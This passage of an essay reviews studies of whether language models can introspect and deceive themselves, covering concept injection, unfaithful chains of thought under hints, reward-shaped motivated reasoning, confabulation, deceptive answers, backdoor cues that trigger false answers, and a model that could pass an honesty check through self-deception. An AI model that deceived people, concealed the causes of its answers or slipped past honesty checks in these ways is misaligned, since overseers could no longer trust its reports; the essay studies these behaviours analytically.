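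A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because injecting "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the ocean. If it wrote about waves and then said that it must have the ocean on its mind, it would have inferred this from its own text, as Nora might infer her motive from her browser history.

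Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Their true false-alarm rate is clearly far below 20 per cent, but it may not be zero, because a model with a 3 per cent rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

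The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually reported nothing. When it was very strong, the model lost track of the question, as when it described a faint speck of dust after an injection of "dust". Sometimes the model denied having an injected thought while showing the effects of one, as when it wrote after an injection of "ocean" that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

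To test whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. Wrong answers did not increase. He also invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming an injection. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. But when he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected one.

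Another experiment resembles the one on choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not just on how well the word fitted the conversation. The injection also led the model to claim an intention it had never had, much as the man in the choice blindness experiment said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

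Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not give them access to its activations, but several groups have studied models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that such models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms. Suppressing the activation patterns involved in refusing requests improved detection by 53 per cent. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this may have led some models to deny an injection they could otherwise have reported. Those models would be a little like Gil, whose knowledge Marcus thinks is masked, except that researchers could remove the mask and measure how much detection improved.

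Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models detect that something has happened but often cannot tell what, so they guess a common word. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that models detect an injection and identify the concept through largely different mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald's argument also makes Lindsey's 20 per cent more impressive in one respect, because a model that guessed common words would seldom name "amphitheatres".

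### Tampering or an odd question

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection satisfies their first condition, because the input is the same with or without the injection. But they question what the models are detecting, because every altered state in Lindsey's trials was also unusual. A model that could only tell that its state was unusual would do just as well.

They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and put strange instructions in the prompt, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had shown much the same pattern as Claude in the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. In the new trials, both often reported an injected thought even though there was none. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered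 that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed this version too.

These models, then, cannot reliably tell where a disturbance comes from, but they may still be able to tell that there is one, just as a person can know she feels sick without knowing whether food or nerves caused it. Singh and colleagues concede that a model could monitor its states without knowing what had caused them. The strange instructions also presumably changed the models' activations, since all instructions work that way. A model that answered "injected thought" was wrong about the method, but may have been right that something had activated the concept of sushi. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that models detect tampering as such than against the claim that they detect anything about themselves.

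Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the report depends on an internal change and is more than a direct translation of that change into words. In their test, they gave the model a text with ten marked words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which word, if any, was affected. The text was identical each time, and they scored only the first thing the model wrote. Knowing only that something was odd would not have been enough to find the right word.

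| Model | Named the right position (chance is 10%) | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Results also varied widely. When the ten positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order and nothing had been injected, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time and otherwise reported an injection that had not happened. But the models could not have found the right position from the text, and injecting random patterns of the same size did not help them find it, so they were responding to something specific about the concept's pattern.

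Zou and colleagues traced the model's answer to two small groups of components. One affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even if the second group still encoded the position.

This answers part of the objection, since the models have more to go on than a general sense of strangeness, but it doesn't show that they meet the second condition. A burglar alarm can show which window someone has opened without representing itself as having detected a burglar. The two groups still disagree about whether a language model does anything more than this when it reports a position.

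### Changing a state without being told which

To deceive herself, Nora would have to influence her own beliefs, not just report them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can control their internal states. In human neurofeedback, a person might watch a circle that grows or shrinks with some pattern in her brain activity, and try to make it grow without knowing what the pattern is. People can learn to do this with practice.

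Ji-An and colleagues had reported that language models could do something similar, but the models in that study could succeed by writing, or planning to write, a sentence of the right kind. Aoki and colleagues told each model to repeat a fixed sentence and to maximise a score. In one condition the score rose as the model's activations became more positive in sentiment, in another it rose as they became more negative, and in a third it was random. Other sessions used moral acceptability or truth instead of sentiment. Each session lasted 50 turns, and nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured.

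The difference between the first two conditions was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, which covered four open models and several layers of each. All the differences were small, at less than half a standard deviation, and they were concentrated in one model and in the sessions on sentiment. In one typical set of sessions, the activations became more positive over time in all three conditions, even when the score was random, so repetition seems to have had more effect than the feedback.

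Aoki and colleagues' test is very hard because a model has to discover what the score measures before it can control the score. Models do better when they know the target. Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and found that their activations moved towards the pattern for aquariums. The shift was smaller when he told them not to think about aquariums, but still larger than when he didn't mention aquariums at all. Aoki and colleagues note that failure in their test does not rule out control in other tests. Since their test concerns control, it also gives little evidence about whether a model could report the same states if asked.

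### The part of a state that reaches words

Even a person with excellent self-knowledge can't report most of what her brain is doing, such as how it keeps her upright. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similar division in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the parts of a model's activations that it could express in words, whether or not it did so at the time.

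They measured how a tiny change in the activations at one layer alters the activations at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words, and averaged this over many texts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h stands for the activations. The last layer may belong to the current word or a later one, so J also captures effects on what the model might say later. They used J to find a pattern of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary that tends to make the model say that word at some point. They call combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. If a model is silently thinking of football, as they might put it, the pattern for "soccer" should be active before the model writes anything.

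To check, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". In a version of Lindsey's test, they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the prompt. The model later reported detecting lightning, and it had not said the word before then.

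This is partly true by definition, because the researchers had picked out the patterns by their effect on the model's words. A more informative experiment compared these patterns with everything else the model represents about a concept. The researchers split each concept's full pattern into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to replace one item with another. The J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, and the remainder did so in 5 per cent. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space indirectly, its effect fell to zero. A model may therefore hold a lot of information about a concept that does not affect what it says about itself.

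The question a model is asked also affects what it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. When they asked it only to continue the passage, it used the right tense, but the pattern for "past" never became prominent. When they asked when the events took place, the pattern appeared while the model was still reading. The model used the information in both cases, but put it into a reportable form only when the task required it. This may help explain why Lindsey's models detected injections so much less often when he did not mention them.

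It may also help explain the failures in Singh and colleagues' shuffled experiment. An arbitrary direction in a model's activations will mostly lie outside the J-space, so even a model that could report some of its states would probably fail to report that one. However, the studies used different models, and the method can find only concepts expressed by a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss others that the model could report.

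### Which states, and how reliably

The best evidence that models can report their own states comes from experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations. Some models can report that a concept is present, and sometimes identify it, before their own words reveal it. Because the researchers changed the state and kept the text the same, an accurate report must depend on the state in some way. But Claude Opus 4.1 failed about four times in five under the best conditions, and the higher success rates in open models came from easier tasks, selected concepts or special training. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained one model specifically for the task, and it detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. This shows what training can achieve, but models without it may perform quite differently.

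For ordinary states the evidence is more mixed. Models can learn to report preferences they acquired in training, sometimes very accurately. They have shown no special knowledge of their own sampling temperature, or of which sentences they treat as grammatical. Nobody has shown that any model meets Singh and colleagues' second condition. The models in these experiments are older than the best ones now available. Lindsey found that the two newest and most capable models he tested did best, although among the others, more capable models were not consistently better at introspection. Later models may well do better.

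Little of this research concerns anything like evidence, a motive or a tactic. An injected thought of dust is not a reason for anything, and a model detecting it is more like Nora noticing that a tune is stuck in her head than noticing that she is afraid of the scan. The learned preferences come closest to motives, because they explain what the model chooses. After 1,000 training steps, Atkinson and colleagues' model already chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa fairly well. It also readily reported how much noise and price mattered to him, but most of its reports were wrong, and nothing in them indicated this.

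## Whether AI models know why they answer as they do

A model's learned preferences help to explain which washing machine it picks, but people often want to know why it gave a particular answer. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, in which they weigh considerations and work towards a conclusion. This text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate, just as Nora's remark that work has been busy may not explain why she stayed at home.

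Researchers can check whether a model's chain of thought includes what drove its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, first on its own and then with a hint in favour of one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. If the model then argues for the option on its merits and never mentions the hint, its chain of thought has left out the probable cause of its answer.

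Miles Turpin and colleagues reported such omissions in 2023. Other researchers found in 2025 that newer models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still often failed to mention misleading hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin describe the 2025 finding in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026).

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small open models on algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. Some prompts included a hint that an expert favoured an option, and others used formatting to mark an option as correct. The most effective hint inserted the option into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and asked the model to explain its reasoning. The model was then in much the same position as the man who received the wrong photograph and explained why he had chosen it.

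The researchers set the models to always pick the most probable word, so random sampling could not make a model switch answers. The models also rarely switched to an option the hint did not favour, which suggests that the hints did more than make their answers unstable.

When a model gives the hinted answer, someone who sees only that conversation may be unable to tell whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's activations, to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. They left out cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case in which the model switched to the hinted answer above a random case in which it did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

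The probes scored between 65 and 82 per cent at predicting, before the models wrote any reasoning, which answers would switch to the hinted option. Another model, GPT-5 nano, read each finished chain of thought and judged whether the hint had produced the answer. On that narrower question, the probes did about as well before the reasoning began as GPT-5 nano did. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for one of the three models.

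The probes may have picked up signs that the question was hard for the model, rather than signs that it had settled on its answer and then written an excuse for it. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when a question is hard for it, so signs of difficulty would also predict a switch. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switching.

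They could also tell from the activations which option the hint had favoured. In one set of tests on Qwen3 8B, a probe identified it 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, at about chance level in the middle, and 95 per cent of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also identify the hinted option when the model had rejected it, so a model can represent a hint that has no effect on its answer.

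Mirtaheri and Belkin call the switching "motivated reasoning", but a hint is not a desire, a fear or an interest. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so a student who changes her answer after hearing it may be reasonable. She misleads us only if she explains the answer as though she had worked it out herself.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs to make similar ones more likely, may give a model something more like a motive. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll gave models trained in this way goals that conflicted with what the training had rewarded. As training went on, the models' reasoning on five tasks shifted from genuine to motivated, as rated by another model. This happened even though Howe and Carroll had put no direct pressure on the reasoning text.

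A salesman who has worked on commission for years might do something similar. When a new manager tells him to recommend whatever suits the customer, he still concludes that the most expensive sofa suits nearly everyone. His years on commission explain why he reaches that conclusion, even if he never thinks about money while reasoning his way to it.

It is less clear that past rewards give a model a motive. They might give it something like a desire for certain outcomes, or only a habit of producing certain answers. Krstić's functional account probably doesn't avoid this question for Howe and Carroll's models. On that account, selection can give behaviour a misleading function, and rewards do select some outputs over others. But these models met the conflicting goals only when the researchers tested them, so training can hardly have selected the arguments they used to get round those goals.

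### Defending a request that nobody made

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal states of six reasoning models so that they treated a request about one subject as a request about another, without changing the prompt. A model whose prompt asked for a haiku about a mobile phone reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about them. When it had to repeat the request word for word, it named quarks again. The models named the wrong subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99 per cent of the haikus were about the wrong subject.

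Ou then added warnings to the prompt. Even when a warning named the true subject, the models wrote about that subject alone only 3 per cent of the time. In 46 per cent of these cases, one of the smaller models made up a story about the user to explain the discrepancy. For example, it reasoned that the user had first asked for a haiku about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. This fell to 8 per cent when the warning said only vaguely that something was off.

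Ou compares this to human confabulation. Esmerelda's explanation that she had arthritis may be an even closer parallel than the choice-blindness experiment, because the models kept giving explanations even when the truth was available to them.

The result seems to conflict with Lindsey's finding that some Claude models can detect an injected thought. Ou suggests that those models could compare the injected thought with the rest of their input, whereas the altered models had lost what they would have needed for such a comparison. Ou's models were also fairly small, and nobody had trained them to introspect, so larger ones might do better.

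Ou considers the objection that the models only misread the prompt, so that a model that in effect saw the word "quark" accurately reported what it saw. Ou replies that the models misread even an unaltered warning. When the false subject appeared as ordinary text instead, the same kind of warning corrected the mistake. This makes the state look more like a stubborn belief than a misreading.

Even if it is a belief, it came from Ou, not from anything the model wanted. Ou suspects that training models to be helpful shapes their excuses, which tend to attribute the discrepancy to an innocent mistake by the user. That would explain why the excuses are polite, but it would not give the model a motive to believe that someone had asked about quarks.

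### Recognising one's own deceptive answers

Ou's models seem to be misled without having tried to mislead anyone. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that mislead other people, and asked models how likely those answers were to be true. GPT-5 nano judged which answers were deceptive from the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and it mostly agreed with human judges.

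Some models gave deceptive answers even when nobody had asked them to say anything false. On one set of questions, Qwen3 32B gave its deceptive answers an average 0.26 chance of being correct, compared with 0.71 for its other answers. The gap remained when the researchers showed the model its answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. If Qwen had also deceived itself, it should have rated its deceptive answers much higher, so it mostly did not accept what it had told others.

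Asad and colleagues also showed Qwen its earlier responses one at a time, along with a definition of deception, and asked whether each was deceptive. In a separate test, they showed it two of its own responses to the same question, one deceptive and one honest, and asked which it would be more likely to give. They repeated both tests after training the model on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices.

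| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas: deceptive responses that Qwen called deceptive | 88% | 95% |
| Ethical dilemmas: how often it expected to give the deceptive response | 9% | 48% |
| Conflicting pressures: deceptive responses that Qwen called deceptive | 95% | 99% |
| Conflicting pressures: how often it expected to give the deceptive response | 31% | 74% |

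Before the extra training, Qwen wrongly called only 2 per cent of the honest responses deceptive in the first set of scenarios, and 14 per cent in the second. It could therefore tell honest responses from deceptive ones. The training made it expect to deceive more often but did not make it worse at recognising deception.

When Qwen called a response deceptive, it usually added that the deception would have been apparent as it wrote. This is weak evidence that it knew at the time. The researchers had shown it the reasoning along with the answer, so it could have worked this out as a reader would. It might also be mistaken, as Sasha may have been when she said she had always known.

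The researchers therefore looked for the recognition in the activations of Qwen and another model. They found a pattern that distinguished deceptive responses from others while the models were judging them, but it stood out no more than random patterns did while the models were writing deceptive responses. The test was not very sensitive, so the models may still have been aware of the deception as they wrote, but their later verdicts cannot show that they were.

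### What would show an aim to mislead

Asad and colleagues define deception by what a model does, so their results don't show whether it aims to mislead anyone. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) points out that researchers disagree about whether language models can deceive at all, because it is hard to establish what a model intends.

Shkolnikov illustrates the difficulty with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but it has no aim of deceiving anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets out what else we would need to know about a model that gave the same false report:

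1. Did the choice or intention exist before anyone asked about it?
2. Did the model favour the false answer, or did random sampling pick it?
3. Did the model favour it because it would mislead someone?
4. Did the aim come from the model itself, or from its prompt or training?

Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that they had done so. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time, and no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So a model can remember a choice that exists, but it can also report a choice that was never made. Qwen's claims about what was apparent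 while it was writing could likewise be reports of something that never existed.

Sampling can also make a model give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov observed this in some responses to yes-or-no questions about an equipment log the models had been shown. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false.

Shkolnikov tested whether misleading someone matters to a model by varying what that person already knew. The model played a trader that had bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger, and its manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance. Gemma favoured concealing the tip by 33 percentage points more when the manager did not already know about it, and Qwen by 13 points more. The coin-tossing machine would show no such difference. Marcus relied on similar evidence about Gil's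 gardening.

The effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", but only 8 and 1 when it was "no". Even the larger figures do not show whether the aim of concealing the tip was the models' own. When the prompt gave the models a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, also telling them to conceal it raised their preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Any strategy that the prompt did not supply could still have come from the models' training.

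In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) claimed to find deception that models start on their own. They asked 16 models harmless questions about whether one person could contact another under stated rules, and treated a systematic bias in the answers as a sign of a hidden objective. Shkolnikov objects that ordinary limits on the models' abilities could produce the same bias, and that nobody has shown what a model would gain by misleading the user.

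To test for self-deception in this way, researchers would have to treat the model as its own audience. A model rereads its chain of thought as it writes its answer, so slanted reasoning could influence the model as well as the user. Researchers could compare the reasoning a model writes when its answer will depend on that reasoning with the reasoning it writes to explain an answer someone else has already fixed. If only the first were slanted, that would be some evidence that the slant served to influence the model itself. None of these studies has run such a test.

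### Passing a check on honesty

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks gave an early argument for taking self-deception in AI seriously. He imagined that we could read a model's beliefs and make sure it reported them honestly. Such a check would expose a model that lied, but not one that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe. Drawing on Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others, he suggested that selection could favour such self-deceiving models.

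A model that had simply learned something false would also pass the check, without deceiving itself. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name, appeared in the prompt. One version of Qwen2.5 72B was right 97 per cent of the time without the cue and 6 per cent of the time with it. It gave its false answers a 0.87 probability of being correct, compared with 0.89 for its true ones. The researchers had caught many deceptive answers from other models by looking for low ratings, but the method worked no better than chance on this one.

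Asad and colleagues say that such models behave as though they believe their false answers. But a model that has learned to answer falsely might also have learned to rate those answers falsely, and most of the other models with hidden cues rated their false answers much lower. Self-deception would be more worrying than a false belief trained into a model, because its errors would tend to favour whatever the model was trying to do.

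### Has any model deceived itself?

None of these studies shows a model that knows its evidence, motive and tactic and is still misled. Of these three conditions, knowing the evidence is the easiest for a model to meet. Ou's models had the true subject in plain text, and Mirtaheri and Belkin's models answered differently when they saw the question without the hint. This suggests the latter models could reach a conclusion from the question alone, but it does not show that they weighed the question correctly when they followed the hint.

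There is much less evidence that any model knows its own motive. Howe and Carroll's models may have had something like a motive, but a rating of their reasoning cannot show whether they represented it or recognised its influence. Atkinson and colleagues' models learned to report their preferences quite accurately, but they were describing what they chose, not why they accepted a claim.

A model can also describe a tactic without knowing that it is using one. Qwen could identify deceptive responses when it read them, but the researchers found no sign that it recognised the deception while writing. Recognising it would have meant knowing how it was misleading other people, not how it was misleading itself.

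Ou's models and some of those with hidden cues seem the most clearly misled, but other people caused whatever false beliefs they had, so these models have no evident motive. Howe and Carroll's models have the best claim to a motive, but they may not be misled.

A deflationist such as Mele could still say that a model had deceived itself without knowing it. Howe and Carroll's models might be an example, if past rewards can give a model a motive and its answers can express beliefs.

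But the models' reasoning could also give people false beliefs without giving the models any. Training may have made certain answers more likely, and the models may have learned from human writing to put a plausible argument before whatever answer they give. Their chains of thought would then be unfaithful explanations. This seems the better explanation of the experiments with hints, because it accounts for the results without supposing that the models wanted anything. Reasoning may still affect some answers, since *Think Before You Lie* reports that longer reasoning tends to make models more honest, which would be hard to explain if they always settled their answers first.

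The case of the rewarded models is harder to decide. We could test such a model by giving it a second task in the same conversation that it could do well only by relying on the truth, and for which training had not rewarded any particular answer. For example, after it had argued that a faulty bridge was safe, we could ask it to plan the quickest safe route for an ambulance. If it sent the ambulance over the bridge, that would be evidence that its own argument had misled it. If it chose another route without being told about the fault, it had probably misled only its readers.
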